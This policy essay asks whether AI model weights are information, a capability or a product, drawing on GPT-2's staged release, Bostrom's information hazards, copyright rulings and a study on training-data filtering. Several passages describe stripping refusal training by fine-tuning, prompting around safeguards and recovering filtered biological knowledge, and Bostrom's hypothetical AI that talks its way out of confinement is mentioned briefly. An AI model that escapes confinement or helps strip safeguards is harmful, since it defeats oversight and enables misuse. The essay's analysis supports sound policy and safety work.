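# Are AI Model Weights Information, a Capability or a Product? How the Answer Affects the Case for Withholding Them

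## What model weights are and what changes when they are released

An AI model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training. Together with the model's architecture, the fixed plan of calculations that uses them, they determine what the model outputs. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights for anyone to download. Researchers, companies and governments have argued about publishing weights since at least 2019, when OpenAI at first held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2. Part of the argument is about what sort of thing weights are. People can copy a file of weights like a document, run it like a machine and sell it like goods, and societies have quite different rules for each.

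### How training produces the numbers

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which consist of many layers of small calculating units with connections between them. A weight is the strength of one connection. Each unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight of the connection it arrived through, adds up the results, adds a number of its own (the bias) and passes the total on, usually after a simple adjustment. Strictly, "parameters" covers both weights and biases, but in discussions of release "weights" and "parameters" mean much the same thing. People give a model's size as its number of parameters.

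Take a single unit that receives the numbers 2 and 3 through connections with weights 0.5 and −0.1, and that has a bias of 0.2. Leaving out the final adjustment, its output is 0.5 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 + 0.2 = 0.9. Suppose the right answer in this training example is 1.5. The training program works out how the error would change if each parameter changed slightly, and then moves each one a small step in the direction that shrinks the error:

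new value = old value − step size × (change in error per unit change in the parameter)

With squared error and a step size of 0.01, the weights become 0.524 and −0.064, and the bias becomes 0.212. The same input now gives about 1.07, which is still wrong but closer.

A real training run makes this correction repeatedly to an enormous number of parameters. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a review of the science written with guidance from more than 100 experts. It says the first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers then adjust the weights further with smaller sets of examples and with rewards for good answers. They usually train the model to refuse harmful requests during this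 later stage too.

When someone runs the finished model, the weights stay fixed. A program cuts the user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through the model's layers, multiplying them by the weights, until it has a score for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a large Chinese model, has 93 layers and a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, according to its model card, or technical description. It has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them to produce any one token, because it sends each token through a small selection of specialised sub-networks.

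A weights file holds long tables of numbers, labelled by layer. No line in it states the capital of France, and no paragraph explains how to write a computer virus, even if the model can answer questions about both. The model's answers on any subject depend on a great many weights at once, and each of those weights also affects its answers on other subjects. Researchers have begun to analyse the internal computations of models, but Bengio and colleagues describe such methods as not yet common. In practice, people find out what a set of weights can do by running it.

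The size of a weight file is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. The largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, so at two bytes each it takes up about 3 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Kimi K3 would need 5.6 terabytes at the same precision, but Moonshot trained it to work with about four bits (half a byte) per parameter, which reduces that to roughly 1.4 terabytes. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, because the file also has to hold scaling factors for the compressed numbers and probably some parts of the network at higher precision. That is still more than 500 times the size of the GPT-2 file.

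File size is a poor guide to what a model can do. In early November 2026, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has the same 2.8 trillion parameters as its predecessor, K3 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Moonshot started from K3, changed some of the layers and trained it further across hundreds of fields. On a ranking based on real users' sessions, its advantage over the average model rose from 0.9 to 5.1 percentage points, according to 问舟's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (2026).

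### The weights and the things around them

News reports often say that a company has "released a model" when it has released only some of the materials involved. With Kimi K3, Moonshot published the weights, a technical report and three of its tools for running the training (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). A technical report explains a method and training code carries it out, but anyone who has only these must still find the data and pay for the computing. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the result of that spending without repeating it.

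A company can release a model's weights without releasing its training data. Moonshot's model card does not disclose K3's pre-training datasets or how the company collected and labelled them, according to the chip maker NVIDIA, which also lists the model. This is why many people object to calling such a release "open source". Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) argues that a user who has the weights but lacks the code and the data (or at least a detailed account of the data) can run and adjust a model but cannot fully study it. The article contrasts this with Olmo, a model that the research institute Ai2 released with all of its code and data. Researchers added new information to Olmo's training data and observed how the model memorised or forgot it, which they could not have done with the weights alone.

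Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model such as GPT-5 from a system such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. A system may also have filters that block harmful requests or answers. These filters are not part of the weights, so a person who downloads the weights does not get them unless the developer supplies them separately.

Last, a model's outputs are the text, images or actions it produces. ChatGPT users receive these outputs but not the model's weights. However, a developer can train a new model to imitate a stronger model's answers, a technique known as distillation. Some of a model's capabilities may therefore pass to others even while its weights stay private.

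### Hosted access and open-weight release

In July 2026, Moonshot offered K3 first through hosted access and then as an open-weight model. It initially opened the model to users through its website, its apps and a programming interface. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the announcement, promised the full weights by July 27. Until then, users could send requests and get back answers, but the weights stayed with the company. On July 27, Moonshot published the weights on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, which made K3 an open-weight model.

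Developers who host a model can offer different levels of access without handing over the file. Some allow use only through one application, some let customers connect their own software, and some let customers fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on their own examples. The researcher Toby Shevlane calls such arrangements structured access, meaning controlled use that does not give the user the means to copy or alter the model. Open-weight release removes that control, which has several consequences.

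Anyone who has the file can make an identical copy and pass it on. Willison counted seven providers offering K3 through a single marketplace on the day the weights were released. The licence requires a company that sells access to models and has revenue above 20 million dollars over twelve months to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. But a licence restrains only those who respect it or whom the developer can sue. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used in Chinese military work, which Meta's licence forbade.

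Users can also run the model on their own machines, which lets them keep confidential data away from the developer. The NTIA, a US government agency that reviewed open-weight models in 2024, gave hospitals and banks as examples of users for whom this matters. The largest models are hard to run this way. The download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* gives a short command that starts the model, but the command requires a machine that can hold well over a terabyte of weights, and a consumer graphics card has a few tens of gigabytes of memory. Most people who use the open weights of such a model will do so through a rented data centre. According to the NTIA, a model's size and use affect how well legal measures such as takedown requests can work, because large models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres.

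The ability to modify a model is probably the change with the widest effects, good and bad. Fine-tuning costs far less than training from scratch, and people use it to adapt models to neglected languages or to specialised work such as drafting medical notes. The same procedure can undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Özcan and colleagues point out that this can also happen by accident, when a well-meaning user fine-tunes for another purpose and does not notice that the safeguards have weakened. Users also get around the safeguards on hosted models with cleverly worded requests, and some researchers have removed them through a developer's own fine-tuning service. However, the host can detect some of these attempts and respond for every user at once.

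A company that hosts a model can log requests, look for signs of misuse and close accounts. Once a developer publishes the weights, it cannot monitor how the model is used on other people's computers. A company that rents out the model may monitor its own customers, but it does so by its own choice or under its own legal duties.

A developer cannot take weights back once they are released. Hugging Face can delete a page, which Bengio and colleagues think significantly hinders many casual misusers, but anyone who already has a copy can upload it elsewhere. The French company Mistral once distributed a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point of removal. A developer who finds a flaw after release can publish a corrected version, but users may not adopt it. For this reason, the NTIA observed that any restriction on wide availability works best on models whose weights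 have not yet been released.

Withholding can also fail, because thieves or insiders may take weights that a company meant to keep. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, but cited research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. A developer that offers hosted access can release the weights openly at any time, but cannot undo the release.

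### Hazard, risk and the three descriptions

People arguing about release often confuse hazard with risk, which safety specialists distinguish. OPSS, Britain's product safety regulator, defines a hazard as "a potential source of harm". The international standard, as quoted in Electropedia's *risk* (2013), defines risk as a "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". For example, a tiger in a cage is still a hazard, but the cage lowers the risk by making it less likely that the tiger will hurt someone.

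The distinction between hazard and risk matters for weights because publishing them can change the risk without changing the weights themselves. As a hypothetical example, suppose each person who tries to misuse a model has a 1 percent chance of success, independently of the others. If ten people try, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 percent. If a hundred try, it is about 63 percent. Release could also reduce risk if defenders use their copies to find and repair weaknesses first. An evaluation showing that a model can do something dangerous therefore identifies a hazard, but it doesn't establish the marginal risk of release, which is the risk added beyond what existing models and other sources already make possible.

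How to go about settling that depends on what one takes weights to be. There are three main candidates.

Viewed as information, weights are a record of what training extracted from data, and publishing them is a form of communication. The danger lies in the information that spreads, and would be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an information hazard, a risk arising from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

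Viewed as a capability, weights matter because of what a person with suitable hardware, software and instructions can make the model do. Most of these capabilities are dual-use, meaning they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends.

Viewed as a product, weights are something a developer supplies to others, for money or for free. The maker or seller can then owe duties of safety, warning, repair and compensation to the people affected.

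If someone downloads an open-weight model, strips out its safeguards and uses it to break into a hospital's computers, the three views of weights raise different questions. Someone who thinks of weights as information will ask whether the attacker got anything that was not already in print, and will look to secrecy or delayed publication as remedies, which raise free-speech objections. Someone who thinks of them as a capability will care less about what was in print than about whether this attacker could have broken in without the model, and will look to tests before release and limits on access, including export controls. A product lawyer will ask whether the model was defective, whether the developer foresaw this use and warned of it, and who should pay the hospital. That could be the developer, the person who altered the weights or the company that rented computers to the attacker, and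 Bengio and colleagues regard it as unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

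## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

In the 2019 debate over GPT-2, people described model weights as information, as a capability and as a product. OpenAI, then a small research lab that had started as a non-profit, announced the model on February 14. It had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. Given a few lines, GPT-2 could continue for a page or more and stay fairly coherent, much better than earlier text generators could. In one published sample, it continued an invented news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes and made up a biologist, Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz.

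In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced that it would withhold the full GPT-2 model for fear of malicious use and release a much smaller version instead. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

*The artefacts of intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis (Shevlane, 2023), uses 42 interviews with 37 people, mostly AI researchers, conducted between 2019 and 2021, to reconstruct how OpenAI came to release GPT-2 in stages. A senior OpenAI employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, remembered using GPT-2 at an airport that winter to write fake news about Brexit and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting. Some samples were good on the first try, and they frightened colleagues who saw them.

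Cameron also gave a reason that had little to do with GPT-2 itself. OpenAI expected that researchers would one day need to hold back dangerous models, and it wanted them to get used to the idea while the stakes were low. The timing also had to do with Google, whose researchers had published work on a similar design in January 2019 and named long, realistic articles as one of its exciting uses. OpenAI staff doubted that Google would draw attention to the risks, so they wanted to speak first.

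### What OpenAI published and what it held back

GPT-2 came in four sizes, and OpenAI released the weights one size at a time. (In February it gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. It later changed these to 124, 355 and 774 million.)

| Date in 2019 | Weights published | Published alongside | Weights still withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million | Paper; code for generating text | 355 million, 774 million, 1.5 billion |
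| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes; part of the training text; first results on detection | 774 million and 1.5 billion (partners only) |
| August 20 | 774 million | Six-month report; a standard agreement for sharing models | 1.5 billion (partners only) |
| November 5 | 1.5 billion | Updated report; a program that detects GPT-2's text | None |

In February OpenAI also held back the training code and the dataset, but outsiders could work out a good deal of both. The paper described how OpenAI had built the model, and the published code showed the network's structure. According to the announcement, the training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well, so others could collect a similar set. Connor Leahy, a German undergraduate who tried to rebuild GPT-2, told Shevlane that the published code was "basically 80%" of what he needed.

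OpenAI had disclosed the method, but outsiders could not download the trained weights. Shevlane describes a trained model as roughly code plus data plus computing, and puts the cost of computing for the largest GPT-2 at 25,000 to 50,000 dollars. A competent team with the money could still train its own model. OpenAI knew this, and said its strategy would initially limit who could do so and give everyone else time for discussion.

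### Nine months of evidence

OpenAI used the months between releases to study how people might misuse GPT-2. It worked with four outside research groups and reported the results in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University tested whether readers believed GPT-2's articles. OpenAI reported in August that 72 percent of one group judged them credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. A person had chosen which of GPT-2's samples the readers saw, much as a propagandist would, so the result reflects human selection as well as the model's writing.

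The Cornell group also compared three sizes of the model on a ten-point credibility scale. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the 1.5-billion model 6.91. The last doubling in size added only 0.19 points, compared with 0.65 for the previous one. OpenAI said this smaller gain made it more inclined to publish the largest model.

This was an argument about marginal risk. With the 774-million-parameter model already public, the next larger one would not fool readers much more often. But the survey measured only how credible readers found a finished article. In May, OpenAI had said that it was also easier to get coherent text from the largest model than from the 355-million version. Someone who wants to generate ten thousand fake articles may care more about that ease than about a fifth of a point in credibility.

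GPT-2's output was hard to detect reliably. OpenAI trained a program that recognised text from the largest model about 95 percent of the time, but it thought a system in real use would probably need 99.9 percent or better. Suppose a website checks a million posts, of which 10,000 are machine-written, and the detector is right 95 percent of the time about both kinds. It catches 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 posts by people, so only about one in six flagged posts is machine-written. With 99.9 percent accuracy, about ten in eleven flagged posts would be machine-written.

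The work on detection also gave OpenAI a reason to release the weights. Detectors were more accurate and robust when trained on the output of larger models, and anyone with the largest GPT-2 could generate unlimited output from it. OpenAI also published its detector, and conceded that this would help forgers evade it.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material and generated synthetic propaganda for each ideology, which showed that extremists could misuse the model. OpenAI found some online discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases, and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. Because OpenAI could not log what people did with downloaded copies, a careful spammer might have left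 nothing for it to find.

### Who else built it

By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Most followed its example and kept their larger models private, though not always because they agreed with it. The Israeli company AI21 thought people were exaggerating the danger of fake news, but held back out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about it. A Hugging Face employee told Shevlane that releasing a large model would have been unfair to OpenAI, because Hugging Face had borrowed so much from GPT-2. NVIDIA trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters and published the code without the weights. According to Cameron, it wanted to avoid bad publicity.

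In late May a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, a model of the same type as GPT-2, designed to write fake news. They had trained it on news articles with their headlines and web addresses, so a user could steer it by giving it a headline and the address of a site to imitate. Readers found its propaganda more trustworthy than propaganda written by people. The project had taken about two months. The team published the training code but not the largest generator. The lead author, Rowan Zellers, sent that model to researchers who asked by email, after searching for their names on Google to check who they were.

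Leahy announced in June that he had rebuilt the largest GPT-2 and meant to publish it. He had spent about 200 hours on the project and used about $43,000 worth of computing that Google gave him for free. OpenAI's head of policy, Jack Clark, called him and described how propagandists might use such a model, but Leahy still leaned towards release. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of superintelligent AI, told him that GPT-2 would probably do little harm but that he should hold back anyway, because labs would be less cautious with dangerous models later if other people mocked or undercut a lab for being cautious. Leahy changed his mind at once and kept his weights private. His copy had turned out much worse than the original. Zellers thought that he had used too little data and missed some settings, so OpenAI's paper and code had not quite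 been enough to reproduce the model.

On August 20 OpenAI wrote that nobody had yet publicly released a model of the largest size. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University with no background in language modelling, released one. On standard tests it generally scored between OpenAI's two largest models. They had trained ten versions using $500,000 worth of free computing from Google, and the first was the best. Gokaslan told Shevlane that most of the computing had been wasted, and that a patient person could train such a model for under $10,000. In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a slightly larger model that let users choose the style of its text, such as that of a Reddit forum for conspiracy theories.

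Shevlane estimates that OpenAI's policy delayed malicious actors' access to a model like the largest GPT-2 by about four to seven months. OpenAI waited nearly nine months to release that model. By November it acknowledged that others had released larger models, and said it had kept to its schedule so that people would have one complete staged release to learn from.

OpenAI may have shortened the delay by being so strict with researchers. When Zellers's group asked for access, OpenAI offered a limited demonstration of a smaller version, without the weights. The Brown students also wanted to study GPT-2, and built their own version when OpenAI did not give them access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, proposes that a neutral board decide who gets early access during a staged release. Outside testers would then have less reason to fear that the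 developer would cut them off for publishing unflattering results.

### Knowledge, tool or publicity

OpenAI took some of its vocabulary from fields that deal with dangerous knowledge. It called its approach an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a phrase from computer security, and compared it to debates about publication in biotechnology. Many researchers also thought of a trained model as knowledge but drew the opposite conclusion. Shevlane often met the view that scientists exist to produce knowledge, that models count as knowledge, and that knowledge is nearly always good for society. A postdoctoral researcher at an American university argued that nobody would understand what a model was good or bad for until many people could try it. A doctoral student at Berkeley agreed but pointed out that once everyone has established that a model can be misused, it is too late to withhold it.

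Fear of dangerous knowledge does not explain OpenAI's decision well, because OpenAI published the method, which is the part scientists would ordinarily call the knowledge. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the decision annoyed many researchers because no one could replicate the results without the code and training details, but it also reports that two Brown students had just replicated them.

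OpenAI treated GPT-2 as a tool in its list of feared misuses, which included misleading news, impersonation, fake social media posts, spam and phishing. A spammer does not need to learn anything from GPT-2, only to get a lot of passable text cheaply. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision in much the same terms. People had compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which also made fakes possible. The article replied that faking had never been so easy and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

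Critics who also thought of GPT-2 as a tool disputed how dangerous it was, or whether withholding it would help. Some said that its output was too unreliable for a propagandist, or too hard to steer. The objection about steering became much weaker when CTRL came out. Others thought that people would replicate the model so quickly that withholding it was pointless. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), on the website fast.ai, made a case for release because hardly anyone had yet argued that side thoughtfully, but left open whether OpenAI should have released the model.

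Zellers thought that withholding such models was more dangerous than releasing them, because researchers needed them to build defences. Grover, once adapted for detection, was good at spotting its own fakes. Shevlane asked whether, by the same logic, it would be safe to give the public a thousand machine guns and a thousand bulletproof vests. Zellers agreed that it would not, but thought that researchers should still have the guns to study. This is a reasonable case for giving researchers access, but a weaker one for giving everyone access, because defences have to be good enough and websites have to use them. OpenAI did not think its own detector's 95 percent accuracy was high enough to rely on alone.

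Some researchers had dismissed OpenAI's decision as a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called a headline about an AI "too dangerous to release" overwrought, though she also found GPT-2's text astoundingly humanlike. Shevlane explains that the suspicion came easily because a lab that says its model has new and dangerous abilities is also claiming a breakthrough, and university researchers already felt that company labs took more than their share of the credit.

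GPT-2 was an ordinary step forward by some measures and a large one by others. One researcher joked on Twitter that it had beaten the previous record on a set of Wikipedia articles by 0.8 and was therefore dangerous now. The figure was right. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had fallen from 18.3 to 17.48 on those articles. On another test in OpenAI's announcement, where a model has to use a whole passage to guess its last word, perplexity had fallen from 99 to 8.6.

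OpenAI was not selling GPT-2. It released the code and the small model under a standard free licence, with an added request that people use GPT-2 responsibly and label its output, and Shevlane knew of no attempt at enforcement. OpenAI's first commercial product was GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, in 2020. Google had a clearer commercial interest in 2019. Leahy, the Brown students and the teams behind Grover and CTRL all trained their models on Google's cloud computers, and Gokaslan thought the company gave computing away because GPT-2 was good marketing for its chips. Google's staff asked the Brown students to release their model quietly. The idea of weights as a product therefore came up mainly in suspicions about motives, and much less in discussion of what a developer owes to people harmed by its model.

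Shevlane's interviews are better evidence of which arguments researchers used than of how many held each view. Most of the people Shevlane emailed never replied, and those who did were probably more interested than average in AI risk or in publication. Some seemed to treat Shevlane as a journalist and became defensive.

### GPT-2 and later models

GPT-2 was a weak model, and OpenAI said so at the time. It usually took a few tries to get a good sample. The results were reasonable about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and could be poor on technical ones. The model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. It could not have helped anyone break into a hospital's computers, so the fact that OpenAI found no misuse in 2019 is very little evidence about models that can write working software or find security flaws. It is also not clear evidence that staged release worked,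 because one would expect the same result if GPT-2 had been harmless all along.

OpenAI released the versions of GPT-2 from smallest to largest, on the assumption that smaller models were safer. That was roughly true within a single family of models with the same training, but it holds less well now. Grover was already an exception, because its training data made it better at writing fake news than a GPT-2 model of similar size. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro performs much better than K3 with the same number of parameters. A developer who wanted to stage a release today would have to order the versions by what they can do, which means testing them first.

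The quick replications were also possible partly because GPT-2 cost relatively little to train. GPT-3's computing cost around 5 million dollars by one estimate, at least a hundred times as much as GPT-2's, and no comparable open model existed when Shevlane was writing the thesis. A higher training cost gives a developer more time before others catch up, unless the weights leak. In 2022, Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion, planning to offer hosted access first and release the weights later. The weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), whereas serious research into a model's effects on society generally takes weeks or months and sometimes years. Some developers still publish weights after a delay, as with the Chinese model GLM-5.3 in 2026.

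## Weights as hazardous information

If weights are information, the danger in releasing them is an information hazard. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines this as a risk that comes from the actual or possible spread of true information, where that information may do harm itself or enable someone to do harm. The paper catalogues such risks without estimating how common they are. Bostrom thought that in many cases the best response was to ignore the hazard, because information usually does so much good.

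Weights are information at least in an engineer's sense, since any computer file is a string of ones and zeros. They are also information in a richer sense, because training adjusted each number in response to a body of text and left traces of that text in the file.

The word "true" in the definition is harder to apply to weights. A model's answers can be true or false, but a weight of 0.524 can't be either, because it doesn't describe anything. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that 23.4 percent of Kimi K3's claims were false on a Moonshot test of deliberately difficult questions, compared with 8.3 percent for K3.1 Pro. Bostrom's paper excludes harm from false information, which was much of what people feared from GPT-2. The definition can still cover weights if we treat them as a recipe. "Run these numbers through this architecture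 and you will get fluent news stories" is a true statement, and a propagandist can act on it.

The harm also has to come from the information's spread. Bostrom's definition covers possible spread, so weights on a company's private server can qualify if thieves might take them, even if no harm ever happens. Convergence Analysis, a research group, adds that there should be some specific reason to expect a risk, and that calling all biological research an information hazard would not help. By that standard, most small published models are not information hazards, and GPT-2 was a marginal case.

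People often use "information hazard" more loosely than Bostrom did. LessWrong, a discussion site where the term is popular, describes an information hazard as true information that could harm people "if known", but Bostrom's definition does not require anyone to know the information. This difference is decisive for weights because nobody knows the contents of a weights file the way a chemist knows a formula.

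### Data, ideas, attention and templates

Bostrom sorted information hazards partly by how the information is conveyed. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence or the blueprint of a bomb. Weights fit this category best because they are long and exact, and someone who has only the general idea of a model must pay for training to get them.

An idea hazard arises from a general idea, even without such detail. Bostrom's example is the idea of making a bomb from nuclear fission, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Demonstrating that something is possible can help others to repeat it, so an AI developer can create an idea hazard by announcing a result while keeping the weights private. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software and build complete attacks on them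 by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. Five months later, the Chinese company Zhipu had a model with similar abilities, GLM-5.3, and had published its weights. Anthropic's announcement had shown every competitor that such a model was within reach, though nobody outside Zhipu can say how much this contributed to GLM-5.3.

Drawing attention to information can be hazardous even when the information is already public, because an attacker has many options and may not know which are worth trying. Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*, a fairly dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Similarly, OpenAI's refusal to share GPT-2 prompted the Brown University students to build and publish their own version.

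Bostrom's template hazard concerns imitation, as when someone copies a bad role model or a firm copies a rival's way of working. It applies only loosely to weights. A developer can train existing weights further, as Moonshot did with its own when it turned K3 into K3.1 Pro. A developer who starts from someone else's weights may inherit abilities and faults that nobody has identified.

Bostrom gave dangers from AI systems an entry of their own. An "artificial intelligence hazard" is one where the threat comes mainly from a program's cognitive sophistication, and Bostrom had in mind a superintelligent program that hacks or talks its way out of confinement. The paper's table lists this entry among risks from information technology. However, the text says that AI hazards do not generally count as information system hazards, because a category broad enough for every danger of intelligence would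 not be very illuminating. (In a sense, Bostrom remarks, the human brain is an information system too.)

Two other entries come closer to the misuse of an open-weight model. A development hazard arises when progress in a field gives people new capabilities that have bad consequences. An "information infrastructure misuse hazard" arises when a system works as designed but serves a harmful purpose, such as when a tyrant inherits a government database. Someone who uses a downloaded model to break into a hospital's computers is misusing a working system in much this way. So even in Bostrom's scheme, much of the danger from weights falls outside data hazards, the category that weights most resemble.

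### A genetic sequence, an encrypted file and a compiled program

Model weights could be a data hazard even though people cannot read them. Bostrom's first example of a data hazard is a pathogen's genetic sequence, which is a long string of letters. A person learns nothing from reading it, and even an expert needs a laboratory, materials and skill to use it.

But the sequence describes a real organism, so a published version can contain mistakes. It also concerns only that organism, so a journal or database can judge that sequence on its own. The weights of a general-purpose model serve both the hospital that drafts medical notes and the criminal who writes malware, and a developer cannot publish them for only one.

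Posting an encrypted file of dangerous instructions doesn't reveal them while the key is secret, but it amounts to posting the instructions if the key is already public. Weights are more like the file with a public key, because the software for running them is free and the hardware can be rented. However, decrypting a file returns only the document that was encrypted, whereas a model can answer questions nobody has asked before and write programs that appear nowhere in its training data, so nobody can list in advance everything it can produce.

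The closest comparison to model weights seems to be a compiled computer virus. A compiled program has been translated from the code that programmers wrote into a form that a computer can run but few people can read. A compiled virus does its damage by running, whether or not the person who launched it understands how it works. Unlike weights, a virus usually has a readable original and an author who knew what it was for. Most people would call the virus a tool, though one could call it an information hazard because it embodies accurate information about how to damage a computer. All software can be regarded as both a text and a machine, which also complicates free-speech law.

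### The argument from dangerous knowledge

The case for treating weights as hazardous information can be set out in four steps:

1. The weights of a capable model encode dangerous knowledge.
2. Releasing the weights spreads that knowledge.
3. Nobody can recall knowledge once it has spread.
4. Developers and governments should therefore apply to weights the rules they apply to dangerous knowledge, such as secrecy, delay or restricted circulation.

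The first premise depends on what it means for weights to contain knowledge. Models certainly memorise some texts. If a passage occurs many times in the training data, as the lyrics of a famous song do, training can shape the weights until the model reproduces it almost exactly. But a model cannot memorise everything. The file of the largest GPT-2 model is less than a tenth of the size of its training text, too small to hold that text word for word even with very good compression.

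### Do weights hold copies of works?

Two courts considered whether a model's weights are a copy of the works it was trained on in November 2025, and they reached opposite results. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, decided in London on November 4, the picture agency Getty argued that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion were an infringing copy of its photographs, and that Stability had brought those weights into Britain. The High Court accepted that an infringing copy can be intangible, but held that weights that do not store or reproduce the photographs are not a copy of them, even though the photographs influenced the weights during training. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

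In *GEMA v OpenAI*, decided on November 11, the Munich regional court held that OpenAI's models did contain the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists, had obtained the lyrics from ChatGPT with simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models don't store particular texts and only reflect what they learned from the training data as a whole. The court found it sufficient that the lyrics were fixed in the parameters in a way that let people extract them. This ruling, too, was open to appeal.

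The same court went further on July 31, 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, an American company whose model generates music. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the judges compared the model to JPEG pictures and MP3 recordings, which are still copies even though they discard some detail. They found that Suno had infringed copyright in six compositions by memorising them in the model, and separately by offering the model to the public. Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) reports that Suno must pay damages.

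The Freelance describes the Suno ruling as a direct contradiction of *Getty*. The two courts disagreed about how to describe a model, but they also considered different facts. In the Munich case the model reproduced the songs, whereas the London judge worked on the basis that Stable Diffusion did not store the photographs. Both results are consistent with the view that weights contain whatever people can retrieve from them.

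Retrieval is also a sensible test for hazards, but copyright cases only partly support the first premise, because copyright protects a particular form of expression and danger seldom depends on exact wording. A model that explains a dangerous technique in new sentences may hold no copy of any text about it, while reciting a Christmas song from memory is harmless. To find out whether weights hold knowledge in the sense that matters for safety, evaluators have to test what the model can do without particular sources.

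### What filtering the training data removes

Bostrom suggested that people who worry about some kinds of information could invest less in discovering them. Similarly, a developer can keep documents out of the training data if the model would learn dangerous facts from them. This should leave a gap in the model's knowledge that is hard for anyone to fill.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They used harmless questions on topics related to biological weapons as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text each, some on the full data and some on filtered data.

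Their filter had two stages. The first passed any document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words to the second, a small language model that checked whether the document was really about the unwanted subject. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the first stage flagged, which was 8.42 percent of the documents in the main part of the training.

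On the standard multiple-choice test, a model that always picks the longest answer gets 46 percent right, compared with 25 percent expected from blind guessing among four options. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model judged each answer separately, so it could not compare them. The filtered models did about as well as chance on this version, and filtering did not noticeably harm their general knowledge.

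O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant scientific text. This ran for up to 10,000 steps and took around 17 hours on two powerful chips. The filtered models resisted it better than the other models in the study. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within several hundred steps, and some in the study failed even when the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

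These results favour the first premise. The weights of a model trained without the documents lack a certain kind of knowledge, and an attacker has to do considerable work to restore it. Safeguards added later seem more often to hide knowledge that is still in the weights.

Filtering did not stop the models from using knowledge that someone else supplied. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the summary with the question. The filter had removed facts about biology but not the ability to read and apply a paper, which the models had learned from the rest of their training data. Another safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a subject, prevented the models from using the summaries, but no defence in the study withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text. O'Brien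 and colleagues point out that a person could also look up any facts the model can look up, so the model might add little. That argument is more convincing for an expert than for a beginner who cannot follow the paper.

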